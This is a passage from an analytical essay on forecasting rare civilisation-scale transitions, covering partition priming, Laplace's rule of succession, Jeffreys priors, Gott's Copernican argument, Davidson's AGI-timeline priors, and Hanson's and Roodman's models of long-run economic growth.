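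In *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman (2025) summarise the experiments in which Fox and Rottenstreich demonstrated the effect in 2003. In one experiment, 41 people answered questions with the two-way wording and 53 answered the same questions with the many-way wording. Exactly 19 per cent of the two-way group's answers were a half, compared with 8 per cent of the many-way group's. Answers of exactly one divided by the number of possibilities, such as one in seven for Sunday, made up 19 per cent of the two-way group's answers and 49 per cent of the many-way group's.

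In another experiment, people had some evidence to use. They read part of a letter recommending a job applicant and then estimated the applicant's chance of success. The median answer was 40 per cent with the two-way wording and 23 per cent with the many-way wording.

Those groups were small, so Ding and Feldman repeated four of the studies with 603 Americans. They found the effect again in most scenarios, including the job application, but it was weaker. They found no consistent support for it in one of the original questions or in a study where people chose between bets. The effect is probably real, but the original figures probably overstate it.

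Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, suggest that this happens because people start by giving every listed outcome the same probability and then adjust too little towards what they believe. Across five studies, they found the effect both for separate events and for quantities divided into ranges. It shrank as people's knowledge of the subject grew, but remained among leading decision analysts, whose job includes drawing up such lists.

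Partition dependence also persists when people have money at stake. In *How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field*, Sonnemann, Camerer and colleagues (2013) found signs of it in a laboratory market, a several-week experiment on basketball and football results, and markets where traders bet on economic statistics. They also found that bettors on horse races overrated long shots when fewer horses were running, using data that Caltech's *Psychology influences markets* puts at 6.3 million starts between 1992 and 2001. The researchers concede that another theory might explain any one of these results, but they know of none that explains all of them.

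The principle of indifference, also called the principle of insufficient reason, is an old rule that assigns equal probabilities to all possibilities when there is no reason to favour any of them. Like the classical interpretation of probability, it has the weakness that the answer depends on how the possibilities are listed. For estimating the probability that the hottest day will be a Sunday, a list of all seven days is plainly better than "Sunday" and "not Sunday", because the weather doesn't depend on the day of the week. The possible futures of civilisation are not interchangeable in this way, so no list of them is plainly the right one.

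*The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, a mathematical model of judgement, shows why ignorance makes this worse. In the model, a person in effect starts with a few imaginary observations, spread evenly over the listed outcomes, and adds real ones. Many real observations outweigh the imaginary ones, but someone judging the next transition has hardly any, so their answer stays close to one divided by the number of listed outcomes. Unsure respondents will therefore tend towards 50 per cent if a survey asks only whether a transition will happen by 2126, and towards 20 per cent if it lists "a transition" as one of five futures. Answers near those figures may mostly reflect how many options the survey listed.

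### Checks before using a count

A forecaster can protect herself against some of this by writing down, before she looks at the record, how much of humanity the change must reach, how deep it must go and what makes two beginnings separate. Otherwise she can decide whether to count the Indus signs or the Hawaiian chiefs after seeing how each would change her estimate.

She should then estimate the probability at several levels of detail and check that the answers are consistent. Suppose she gives each of 11 regions a 1 per cent chance of starting a new mode of production this century. The chance that at least one does so must then lie between 1 per cent, if they all start together or not at all, and 11 per cent, if no more than one can start. If the regions are independent, it is 10.5 per cent. If she also believes that the world as a whole has a 20 per cent chance of such a start, at least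 one of her estimates is wrong. To get the probability of a transition, she also has to multiply the chance of a start by the chance that the new mode of production then spreads to most of humanity.

The same test works for outcomes. She can estimate the probability of any transition, and on another day estimate the probabilities of faster growth, lasting collapse and every other kind of transition, defined so that they don't overlap. The separate probabilities should add up to the first estimate. Fox and Clemen's results suggest that they often won't, and that they will be too high if she lists many kinds of transition. The gap between the sum and the first estimate roughly measures how much the list is influencing her.

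The level of detail should suit the decision. Someone designing a store for nuclear waste needs the chance of a change, from any cause, large enough to make people forget the site or dig it up. An investor in one technology needs the chance of a much narrower event, which will have few precedents or none. A government that wants to know whether its country will be transformed should estimate the chance that the transition reaches the country from anywhere, not just the chance that it starts there, because, as Richerson and colleagues note, societies get most of their technology from other societies. North-western Europe, for example, got both farming and writing from elsewhere.

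## What statistics can do with one, two or no past cases

Dividing the number of past cases by the length of the record gives a rate of zero when there are no cases, which would mean the event could never happen. With one or two cases the rate is positive, but one more case would raise it by at least half. Statisticians handle both problems by starting with a prior, a set of probabilities for the different values the rate might have, and revising it with Bayes' theorem. This gives a usable estimate even when there are no past cases, but with so little data the estimate depends heavily on the prior and on the date from which one starts counting.

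### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out the classic method of this kind in the eighteenth century. He imagined a series of trials, each with the same unknown probability *p* of success, and treated every value of *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely at the start. For a given *p*, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After *n* failures, Bayes' theorem therefore gives each value of *p* a weight proportional to (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so small values count for more. The chance that the next *m* trials fail as well is the average of (1 − *p*)ᵐ under those weights:

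∫(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁺ᵐ d*p* ÷ ∫(1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* = (*n* + 1) / (*n* + *m* + 1),

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. The chance of at least one success in the next *m* trials is whatever is left over:

*m* / (*n* + *m* + 1).

For a single further trial, this is 1/(*n* + 2). Adding an imaginary success and an imaginary failure to the record, then taking the plain frequency, gives the same answer.

The rule of succession is for people who know nothing except the record. Laplace's example was the sunrise. He took recorded history to be 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, and offered odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that the sun would rise the next day. Zabell's *The Rule of Succession* (1989) describes how later writers ridiculed this bet, often without mentioning that Laplace went on to say the odds are incomparably greater for anyone who understands what governs the days and seasons.

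The rule of succession assumes ignorance by treating all values of *p*, the probability of success, as equally likely. This gives the first trial a 50 per cent chance of success. Zabell calls the assumption of ignorance the rule's Achilles heel, and nobody is that ignorant about civilisation. John Maynard Keynes challenged this kind of reasoning by asking whether, for people who know no Arabic, every statement in Arabic has an even chance of being true.

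Laplace's starting point also makes eventual success certain, since *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1) approaches 1 as *m* grows. Someone who thinks the transition to industry may have been the last can't express that view with the rule. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* discusses the biologist Haldane's alternative, which leaves some probability that a pattern never breaks.

### The length of a trial

The sun rises once a day, but a transition could begin at any moment, so the forecaster has to decide what counts as a trial. Suppose 60 years have passed without an event and we want the chance of an event in the next 60 years. With yearly trials, *n* and *m* are both 60 and the rule gives 60/121, or 49.6 per cent. With ten-year trials it gives 6/13, or 46.2 per cent. With a single 60-year trial it gives 1/3.

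Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, explain the discrepancy with two imaginary seismologists who have watched the same region for ten years without an earthquake but started with different priors. One treats the decade as a single trial, so her prior gave a quiet decade an even chance. Her assistant treats each year as a trial, so his prior gave a quiet decade only a 1 in 11 chance.

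The difference fades once both the past and the future contain many trials, because the extra 1 in the formula stops mattering. Going from yearly to monthly trials moves the 60-year answer only from 49.6 to just under 50 per cent. Sevilla and Erdil get rid of the problem by letting the trials shrink to nothing. After *t* years without an event, the chance of at least one in the next *T* years becomes

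*T* / (*t* + *T*),

which is exactly 50 per cent in the example, whatever units one measures time in.

### Estimating a rate

When the record does contain events, the usual tool is the Poisson model, in which events happen independently at a constant average rate of λ per year. The chance of no event in *T* years is then exp(−λ*T*), as with the constant hazard *h* earlier. The chance of seeing *k* events in *t* years is proportional to λᵏ exp(−λ*t*). The remaining step is to choose a prior for λ.

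Spreading the probability evenly requires choosing a scale, so it is less neutral than it seems. A commenter in *Rethinking Laplace's rule of succession*, a LessWrong discussion, points out that the same chance can be described by its probability or its odds, and a prior that is flat on one scale isn't flat on the other. The statistician Harold Jeffreys devised a rule that gives equivalent priors on every scale. For a Poisson rate λ, his prior is proportional to 1/√λ.

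This belongs (as a limiting case) to the gamma family, whose densities are proportional to λᵃ⁻¹ exp(−*b*λ). Gamma priors make the arithmetic easy. After *k* events in *t* years, one adds *k* to *a* and *t* to *b* and has another gamma density. Jeffreys's prior starts with *a* = 1/2 and *b* = 0, so the revised density is proportional to λ^(*k* − 1/2) exp(−λ*t*). Averaging exp(−λ*T*) over it gives the chance of no event in the next *T* years, and so

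P(at least one event in *T* years) = 1 − (*t* / (*t* + *T*))^(*k* + 1/2).

The 1/2 in the exponent has the same effect as adding half an imaginary event to the record. Sevilla and Erdil instead start with a prior proportional to 1/λ, which adds nothing to *k*. Since that prior gives no sensible answer for an empty record, they recommend adding one whole imaginary event, which gives *T*/(*t* + *T*) again in that case. After 60 years without an event, Jeffreys's prior gives a 29 per cent chance of one in the next 60 years, while their method gives 50 per cent. I know of no argument that settles which is right for transitions.

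The choice of prior matters less with more data. Sevilla and Erdil estimate the chance of an earthquake of magnitude 8 or more in Chile over about seven and a half years. When they use only the last three such earthquakes, the 1/λ prior gives 62 per cent and Laplace's rule with monthly trials gives 76 per cent. When they use the last 14, the 1/λ prior gives 56 per cent and Laplace's rule with yearly trials gives about 60 per cent.

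### Which years to count

Civilisation-scale transitions have far fewer than 14 past cases, and the observation window affects the estimate even more than the prior does. The table gives the plain rate for several windows, followed by the estimates from Jeffreys's prior.

| Window | Events counted | Plain rate per century | Within 100 years | Within 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 years, since our species appeared | 2 | 0.07% | 0.08% | 0.8% |
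| 12,000 years, since farming began, leaving farming out | 1 | 0.8% | 1.2% | 11% |
| 12,000 years, counting farming | 2 | 1.7% | 2.1% | 18% |
| 250 years, since industry began, leaving industry out | 0 | 0 | 15% | 55% |

The third row contains an easy mistake, which is to count the event that determined the start date. Suppose a street has a power cut once every ten years on average, and a resident starts a log on the day of one and keeps it for a year. Her log will contain 1.1 power cuts on average, the first one plus the 0.1 expected in any year, so she will estimate eleven times the true rate. Starting the clock when farming began is the same mistake, because a window chosen that way would contain one transition even if industry had never followed.

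Sevilla and Erdil therefore leave out the event that starts the window. Richard Price, who published Thomas Bayes's work on probability after Bayes died, did something similar in the 1760s. According to Zabell, Price imagined a person newly arrived in the world and took the first sunrise to show only that the sun could rise. The window that starts with our species doesn't have this problem, because neither transition determined its starting date.

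But the rate was probably not constant over that longer window. If two events fell at random in 300,000 years, the chance that both would fall in the last 12,000 is (12/300)², or about 1 in 600. This somewhat overstates the evidence against a constant rate, because the 12,000-year period was chosen after seeing when the events occurred. The hazard was presumably much lower for most of those 300,000 years than it has been since, so an average over the whole window is a poor guide to the present.

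Counting farming may be defensible. Richerson and his colleagues argue that the ice-age climate ruled farming out, so a forecaster could start the observation window when the climate steadied, about 11,600 years ago. Ice cores would then fix the starting date, farming would count as a real event, and the rate would be about 1.7 per cent a century after all. I am not sure how much this helps, because few people would pick that date if farming had not followed.

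The bottom row has the opposite weakness to the top one. It covers only years like our own, but there are so few of them that nearly all of the estimate comes from the imaginary half-event. Adding a whole event instead would raise the 100-year figure from 15 to 29 per cent, whereas in the top row it would raise it only from 0.08 to 0.10 per cent. Sevilla and Erdil warn against using their rule when the record is much shorter than the forecast, as it is for a 1,000-year forecast from 250 years of data.

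That leaves the second row as the easiest to defend. It still rests on one event, so the rate is very uncertain. With Jeffreys's prior, there is a 90 per cent probability that the true rate lies between about 0.15 and 3.3 per cent a century, a more than twentyfold range. That range also assumes that the rate has stayed the same since the Stone Age, so that a transition was as likely in a farming society in 5000 BC as it is now.

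### Predicting from age alone

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a way to forecast how long something will last from its age alone. He thought of it in 1969, on a visit to the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (Caves, 2000) reproduces his account. Gott reasoned that the date of his visit was nothing special, so there was a 50 per cent chance that it fell in the middle half of the Wall's existence. If it did, the Wall would stand for another two years and eight months to 24 years, which is a third to three times its age at the time. The Wall came down 20 years later, within that range.

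Gott (1993) set out the general argument in a Nature paper, *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects*. An observer who arrives at a random moment in something's existence is equally likely to find any fraction of it already over. Its future will be at least *Y* times as long as its past if that fraction is at most 1/(1 + *Y*), which has probability 1/(1 + *Y*). At 95 per cent confidence, its future will be between 1/39 and 39 times as long as its past. Taking our species to be 200,000 years old, Gott predicted that it would last between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years.

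For the industrial growth mode, now 250 years old, the argument gives a 29 per cent chance of an end within 100 years and 80 per cent within 1,000. Gott's formula and the continuous version of Laplace's rule both give these figures, because both reduce to *T*/(*t* + *T*) when nothing has happened yet. The result depends on what we choose to ask about. For settled, food-producing life, which is 12,000 years old, the same formula gives 0.8 and 7.7 per cent.

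Carlton Caves, a physicist, thinks Gott misapplied a true statement, that half of all the things in progress at a given moment are less than halfway through. Gott makes predictions about particular things whose ages he knows. A known age only rules out total lifetimes shorter than that age. The probabilities of longer lifetimes have to come from whatever else we know about things of that kind. Gott's formula leaves out that knowledge, so it gives a woman on her fiftieth birthday a one in three chance of living past 150.

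Gott's formula also fails when the hazard is constant and known. Caves describes an excited atom with an average lifetime of 20 minutes that has already survived for 15. The formula gives it a 20 per cent chance of lasting another hour. The correct answer is 5 per cent, the same as when the atom was new.

Gott tested his rule by applying the 95 per cent version to the 313 world leaders in power on the day his article came out. Gott's *Space Longevity* reports a success rate of 94.55 per cent, with one case left to settle. That is impressive, but Caves's analysis predicts roughly the same rate, because the rule holds for a large group of leaders sampled on one day. The result doesn't show that the rule works for a particular leader whose time in office we know.

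Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, accepts Gott's rule only for things with no identifiable time scale. Growth modes may qualify, since hunting and gathering lasted so much longer than farming that the two give little indication of a typical lifespan. But the rule also requires that we observe a growth mode at a random moment, and people who study growth modes are probably more common at some times than at others.

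A long quiet period does not necessarily mean that things have become more stable. Sometimes they have, as when a newborn's hazard of dying falls over its first weeks, so that a baby who survives them has better prospects than before. But in *The Lindy Effect* (2023), the philosopher Toby Ord shows that things with a longer past can have a longer expected future even when their hazard is constant or rising, as long as we don't know how high it is.

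The forecaster began with even odds on a yearly hazard of 0.01 per cent or 1 per cent. The chance of 250 years without a transition is 98 per cent at the lower hazard and 8 per cent at the higher one. If 250 years pass without a transition, her probability for the higher hazard should fall from 50 per cent to about 8 per cent, and her average hazard from 0.5 per cent a year to 0.09 per cent. Her average falls because she has learned which value is more likely, while the hazard itself stays constant.

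### Replacing the 50 per cent

A natural way to fix Laplace's rule is to keep its method of updating but change its starting assumption. *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Davidson's 2021 report published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, does this for artificial general intelligence (AGI). The report defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. The method would also work for other unprecedented events.

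AI research is usually said to have begun with a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. Laplace's rule with yearly trials would have given the researchers a 50 per cent chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91 per cent chance in their first ten. The ten-year figure is 83 per cent with two-year trials and 99 per cent with monthly trials. Davidson finds these numbers absurd because ambitious research projects rarely succeed in the first year. He adds that an estimate that starts too high will still be too high after updating on the decades of failure since then.

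His method has four inputs. The regime start is the date before which failure tells us very little about the chances afterwards. The trial definition fixes what counts as one attempt. The first-trial probability, 1/*N*, is the chance that the first attempt succeeds. Finally, the number of virtual successes, *v*, sets how firmly the forecaster holds to that probability as failures come in. After *n* failures, her probability for the next trial is

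1 / (*N* + *n*/*v*).

Laplace's rule is the case where *N* is 2 and *v* is 1.

Davidson chooses *v* by asking which updates seem reasonable. Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/100. If *v* is 0.1, then 50 failures cut the probability to 1/600, which he thinks is far too much, since 50 failures would not have been surprising. If *v* is 10, even 100 failures cut it only to 1/110, which he thinks is too little. He prefers values between 0.5 and 1, where 100 failures cut it to between 1/300 and 1/200.

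The first-trial probability matters most, and he returns to reference classes to set it. He lists 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields have achieved, which took a median of 75 years, and allows for the failures that such a list leaves out. He also looks at mathematical conjectures, about 1 in 170 of which are solved in a given year. Assuming that history contains two technological changes with a transformative effect on work and society, and that the chance of another is proportional to the pace of technological progress, he gets an upper limit of 1/130 a year. He calls all these arguments weak and settles on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central estimate.

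If the first-year probability is 1/300, with one virtual success and a start in 1956, the 64 failures up to 2020 reduce the yearly probability to 1/364. When *v* is 1, the chance of success in the next *m* trials is *m*/(*N* − 1 + *n* + *m*). With *N* = 300, *n* = 64 and *m* = 16, the chance of AGI in the 16 years to the end of 2036 is 16/379, or 4.2 per cent. Laplace's rule would have given 20 per cent. The 64 failures make little difference because a forecaster who starts at 1/300 already expects a long wait.

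Changing the definition of a trial makes more difference. Davidson also tries counting each 1 per cent increase in the total years of work by AI researchers as a trial, or each 1 per cent increase in the computing power used for the largest systems. Both were growing fast, so the years to 2036 would contain many trials, and his central estimates rise to 8 and 15 per cent respectively. After combining the versions and allowing for the possibility that AGI is impossible, his final estimate is 8 per cent by 2036 (with low and high estimates of 1 and 18) and 20 per cent by 2100 (5 and 35).

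These figures illustrate the method as of 2021 and, by design, exclude evidence about how capable AI systems were. Forecasters in 2026 still disagree by decades, though many expect AGI much sooner than Davidson's numbers imply. In *Writing*, a collection of short pieces, Ord argues for a very broad spread of dates.

### Objections to Davidson's method

The forecaster Nuño Sempere defended Laplace's rule in the comments on Davidson (2021), *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)*, a forum post introducing the work. He pointed out that it now hardly matters whether a trial is a day or a year. Davidson agreed, but replied that this is true only after so much time that the rule would already have given AGI a high probability. In the early years of a project, the length of a trial matters a great deal.

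Sempere's better objection is that Davidson may have used the same evidence twice. Davidson lowered the first-trial probability because AGI is "highly ambitious", then lowered his estimate again for the years of failure. But perhaps we know that AGI is ambitious only because people have failed to build it, since the Dartmouth researchers had hoped for a significant advance from ten people in one summer. Davidson answers that automating nearly all human work would have looked ambitious in 1956 too, but he concedes that knowing about the failure may have affected his range. If it did, his estimates are too low.

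He also argues against Laplace's rule by showing that a lower initial probability of success can leave a forecaster more optimistic after repeated failure. Suppose someone in 1956 gave a 20 per cent probability to AGI being impossible and otherwise followed Laplace. Success by 2020 was so likely under the rule that failure would have raised her probability of impossibility above 90 per cent, leaving less than 2 per cent for AGI by 2036. If she had started with a first-trial probability of 1/100 instead of 1/2, her probability of impossibility would have risen only to 29 per cent, and her probability of AGI by 2036 would have been 6.3 per cent.

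Other critics object to the assumption that the chance of success is constant. One of the academics who reviewed the report noted that a breakthrough, or a government hostile to AI research, would change the chance from one trial to the next. A commenter in *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* similarly argues that technology tends to improve, which makes later trials more promising. Davidson tested this objection by modelling projects in which researchers have to complete several steps in order. The chance of success began much lower than in his simple model, but after a few decades the two were within a factor of two, because by then only one step might remain. This gives some support to the form of the simple model, but it doesn't help with choosing the first-trial probability. The reviewer also disliked using a single probability to represent so much ignorance and would have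 kept a weighted set of them.

Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a guide to Davidson's report, points out that the choice of reference classes greatly affects the result. The effect is at least as large for civilisation-scale transitions. The next table assumes yearly trials, one virtual success and a regime that starts with industry, which gives 250 failures.

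| First-trial probability | Within 100 years | Within 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 28% | 80% |
| 1/130 (Davidson's upper limit from past transformative technologies) | 21% | 73% |
| 1/1,000 | 7.4% | 44% |
| 1/12,000 (one transition since farming began) | 0.8% | 7.5% |

The record is strong evidence against only the first row. Starting from Laplace's 1/2, the probability of a gap of 250 years is less than half a per cent. From the other three starting points it is 34, 80 and 98 per cent, so the gap favours the lower probabilities, but not by much. Most of the difference between 1/130 and 1/12,000 comes from how much weight the distant past gets. Davidson's limit gives more weight to years in which technology advanced quickly, so modern years get most of it. The figure of 1/12,000 gives all years equal weight, including those in the Bronze Age.

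## Choosing the measure of time: years, people or economic doublings

If the yearly hazard is constant, a transition was as likely in a year of the Bronze Age, when the world held some tens of millions of people, as in a year today, when it holds more than 8 billion. One could instead assume a constant hazard per person-year (one person living for one year) or per doubling of world output. The choice changes which parts of the past count most. Our species has spent 96 per cent of its years hunting and gathering, but about a third of its person-years have come since 1750.

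The formula based on Jeffreys's prior works for all three units. A forecaster only has to replace the years in the record and the forecast period with the person-years or doublings they contain.

### One record, three answers

Counting person-years requires population estimates for all of human history. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) uses Edward Deevey's 1960 figures of 1 million people in 300,000 BC and 3.34 million in 25,000 BC. Roodman's output series puts world output in 10,000 BC at $1.6 billion a year, or $400 per person, which implies 4 million people. Adding conventional population estimates for later dates gives roughly 600 billion person-years before farming, 700 billion from the start of farming to 1750, and 650 billion since, for a total of about 2 trillion. If the population stays near 10 billion, the next century will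 add another trillion.

World output doubled about 17.5 times between 300,000 BC, when a million people produced $400 each a year, or $0.4 billion in total, and 2019, when the world produced $73.6 trillion. Roodman describes a conventional view in which world growth settles at 2.5 per cent a year or less. At 2.5 per cent, output would double 3.6 times in the next century.

| Hazard constant per | Units so far | Units in next 100 years | Within 100 years | Within 1,000 years | Within 100 years, counting only from the start of farming |
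|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 300,000 | 100 | 0.08% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Person-year | 2 trillion | 1 trillion | 64% | 99% | 56% |
| Doubling of output | 17.5 | 3.6 | 37% | 94% | 27% |

The estimated probability of a transition within 100 years ranges from under 0.1% to nearly two thirds, even though every row uses the same two transitions. (The last column again leaves farming itself out of the count.) Two transitions in 2 trillion person-years is a rate of one per trillion, and today's population lives a trillion person-years in about 120 years.

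The last column also shows that the choice of observation window, which changed the yearly estimate fifteenfold, hardly matters on the other two measures, because early populations were too small and early growth too slow for the remote past to count for much. Errors in the population history matter more, but not enough to close the gap between the rows. The 64 per cent estimate falls to 57 per cent if the true total is a quarter higher than 2 trillion, and rises to 72 per cent if it is a quarter lower.

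The dates of the two transitions are some evidence against measuring time in years, because on that measure there was only a 1-in-600 chance that both would come so late. Measured in person-years, farming began about 30 per cent of the way through the record and industry about two thirds of the way, so they are almost evenly spaced. Measured in economic doublings, they came after roughly 2 and 10 of the 17.5. Neither of these measures makes the timing an unlikely coincidence. But anyone who proposes them today already knows when the transitions happened, so the even spacing is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

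The 1,000-year figure for doublings assumes that the economy grows by 2.5 per cent a year for a millennium. That would make it some 50 billion times its present size, which is hard to believe. If growth stopped after the first century, there would be no more doublings, and the 1,000-year estimate would stay at the 100-year figure of 37 per cent.

### Hanson's sequence of growth modes

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised 2000) measures time in economic doublings and argues that the world economy could change dramatically within a century. Hanson started from a history of world output by the economist Brad De Long, who had inferred income per head from the rate of population growth for periods without economic statistics. Hanson replaced the oldest population figures, which were Deevey's, with two newer ones: about 10,000 people 2 million years ago, and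 half a million around 750,000 BC. The newer figures may be no better. Roodman found that the inputs behind the half million multiply out to 9.65 million, and when he wrote to the researcher responsible, the researcher readily assumed that he had made an error.

Hanson first fitted the 54 data points with a sum of exponential curves,

*Y*(*t*) = *A*₁ · 2^(*t*/*D*₁) + *A*₂ · 2^(*t*/*D*₂) + …,

where each *D* is a doubling time. A slow term that starts large dominates until a faster one overtakes it. Four terms fitted with an average error of 1.8 per cent. The best hyperbola, a curve that keeps accelerating until it reaches infinity (in 2004, in this case), had an average error of 10 per cent. But one of the four terms, with a doubling time of 58 years, has no obvious meaning. Hanson thought it was there only because industry took over more gradually than a plain sum allows.

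He therefore tried a form that economists use for inputs that can partly replace one another, known as constant elasticity of substitution (CES). It combines two terms *x* and *y* as

(*x*ᵃ + *y*ᵃ)^(1/*a*).

When *a* is 1, this is the plain sum. When *a* is large, the economy switches abruptly to whichever term is bigger, and when *a* is near 0, it switches very slowly. With this extra freedom, three terms fitted about as well as four had before, with an average error of 1.7 per cent.

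| Growth mode | Doubling time | Became dominant | Gain in output | Speed-up over previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | about 480-fold | about 150-fold |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 190-fold | about 250-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | over 580-fold by 2000 | about 140-fold |

The gain compares output at the end of each mode with what the earlier modes would have produced on their own. The first speed-up compares growth in the hunting mode with the growth of animal brains, whose maximum size doubled every 34 million years.

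The bottom row looks odd because few people would say that industry became dominant in 2020 or that the economy doubles every six years. Both figures follow from a very low value of *a* for the last transition, 0.094, compared with 2.4 for farming. In the fitted model, the world is still partway through a long transition, and the familiar 15-year doubling time blends the old and new growth rates. Hanson explains the difference in *a* by arguing that farming competed with hunting for the same land and labour, whereas better farming freed workers for industry, and industry improved farming in return.

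To forecast the next mode, Hanson assumed that the number of doublings each mode contributes is drawn independently from the same distribution. A mode therefore becomes due for replacement after it has delivered about as much growth as its predecessors did, whereas under a constant hazard per doubling, the chance of replacement during the next doubling does not depend on how many have already passed. If industry lasted for as many doublings as hunting or farming, the CES model would have put the next transition in 1976 or 1996. If it lasted for 16, as the growth of brains did, the date would be 2072. Counting doublings slightly differently gave 2067, 2075 and 2120, and the sum of four exponentials gave 1963, 2032, 2066 and 2162.

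Three of those ten dates had passed when Hanson wrote, and five of the other seven fall before 2100. They provide much less evidence than ten independent estimates would, because they are all calculated from the same few growth modes. One of those modes is the growth of animal brains, and Hanson notes that brain size isn't directly comparable with world output. He also tested the method by fitting both models to data up to 1900. The sum of exponentials predicted that output would grow 35-fold over the following century, close to the actual 37-fold. The CES model, which he prefers, predicted 22-fold growth, because it put the shift to industry about 40 years too late. He concluded that the estimates of timing, which are needed to date the next mode, were less reliable than the estimates of growth rates.

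Hanson ended his May 2000 draft by saying it was hard to escape the conclusion that a very dramatic change is likely within a century. By December he had adopted more cautious wording, which fits the evidence much better. In the final abstract, he claims only that the record "weakly suggests" that a new mode might appear in that time, with a doubling time of days.

### Smooth acceleration

De Long's data also fit a story with no separate modes. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that growth rates rose roughly in proportion to the size of the world economy. A simple formula for this kind of acceleration is

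growth rate of *Y* = *sY*ᴮ,

where *Y* is world output and *s* is a constant. If *B* is 0, growth is steady. If *B* is above 0, a bigger economy grows faster. The usual reasoning is that more output supports more people, who have more ideas, and ideas raise output for everyone who copies them.

Any *B* above 0 implies that output eventually doubles infinitely many times in a finite period, which is absurd. With *B* at 0.55, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 46 per cent, so the next doubling takes 68 per cent as long. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, so the next doubling would take 13 years, the one after that 9, then 6, and output would become infinite about 41 years after 2019.

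Roodman estimated *B* with a version of this formula that adds depreciation and a random shock at every instant. The shocks carry forward, so an epidemic that delays an invention also delays whatever follows from it. The model therefore gives a range of possible histories from the same starting point. Fitted to output since 10,000 BC, it gives an estimate of 0.55 for *B*, with a standard error of 0.05. In the fitted model, output is almost certain to explode to infinity, with a median date of 2047.

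Roodman doesn't believe in infinite output, which would break the laws of physics. He notes that the model leaves out the earth's limited supply of usable energy. When he added natural resources that economic activity uses up, a simulated economy took off and then collapsed to nothing. He thinks the human economy is less stable, in both directions, than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest.

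Most of the historical figures fell near the middle of the model's predicted range, but the model had two long runs of misses. Output exceeded its predictions by a growing margin in 1820, 1870 and 1913. From 1960, output was consistently lower than predicted, because growth did not accelerate as the model had predicted. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?* similarly finds that output per head in the most advanced economies has grown by about 2 per cent a year since 1900, with no sign of speeding up. Independent random shocks shouldn't produce such long runs of misses, and Roodman accepts that his model omits something important about both the Industrial Revolution and the recent past.

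The model is also sensitive to its starting date. When Roodman began the series in 1 million BC, the fitted model gave a 98 per cent chance that the economy would never take off. He mildly prefers the shorter series, partly because language may have changed how people accumulate ideas, but this implies that one formula doesn't cover the whole of the past.

A smooth model has no separate event to which a hazard rate could apply, so the question becomes how likely growth is to get much faster. The answer depends on the size of the economy. With *B* at 0.55 and no shocks, growth becomes ten times faster after about six doublings of output and sixty times faster after about eleven. Roodman and Hanson disagree about whether growth rises in steps, but both measure progress towards the next change by output, and so both get dramatic forecasts for this century.

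### Poor data and explicit models

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, doubts that the early record can support the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 claim that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the start of farming until the twentieth century. As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all go back to one speculative paragraph in an older book. Garfinkel also examined several archaeological datasets that he thought economists had not yet analysed. The best-grounded ones were, if anything, slightly at odds with steady acceleration.

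He is confident that growth sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution. But he found almost no evidence that this continued an older trend, and he thinks a one-off change fits the evidence at least as well. If he is right, the past gives less reason to expect another acceleration.

A commenter on the post replied that a model with three exponential modes has more parameters than a smooth curve, so it ought to fit better even if it is wrong. The commenter thought that people take the three modes seriously mainly because of a traditional belief in two revolutions, which rests on the same kind of guesswork as the population figures, but accepted that the figure for AD 1 is weak. An error of a factor of 1.5 in that figure is enough to remove the apparent acceleration between antiquity and 1500.

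Roodman, who also joined the discussion, observed that the sum of exponentials has little theory behind it. Taken literally, it implies that the seeds of every economic revolution, including those still to come, were already present 12,000 years ago, or 2 million years ago in Hanson's version. He also asked the participants to state an explicit statistical model, because any curve fits any history if an error term with no stated properties can absorb every mismatch. Once a researcher specifies how the errors arise, for instance independently of one another, the data can count against the model. This is how Roodman could find that his own model failed after 1820 and 1960. He came away open to the idea that growth accelerates in episodes.

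Roodman is right about method, but an explicit model cannot make up for invented data. He tested how errors in the early figures would affect his result. Shrinking them all, the oldest most, moved the median explosion date only from 2047 to 2050, and enlarging them in the same way moved it to 2043. So the result changes little if the early figures are all too high or all too low. But the test doesn't address Garfinkel's complaint that the changes between one ancient date and the next are guesses, and we would need reliable data on those changes to distinguish steps from a smooth curve.

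This problem affects the doublings row of the table less, because that row depends only on the total growth between the two ends of the record and the number of transitions. If output in 300,000 BC was half of Roodman's figure, the past contains 18.5 doublings instead of 17.5, and the estimate for the next century falls by less than two percentage points.

### What would justify one measure

Better fits to the same few dates are unlikely to settle which measure is right. The choice needs an account of what causes transitions.

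Years are the natural unit if the cause lies outside the economy and its timing does not depend on population or economic activity. Richerson and his colleagues argue that farming had to wait for the ice age to end, and a larger population would not have ended it sooner. Such a cause may control one transition and have no influence on the next. It also affects the other measures. If farming was impossible during the ice age, the 600 billion person-years before the Holocene are not evidence of how often transitions occur. Leaving them out, while still counting farming as a transition, raises the 100-year estimate from 64 to 75 per cent.

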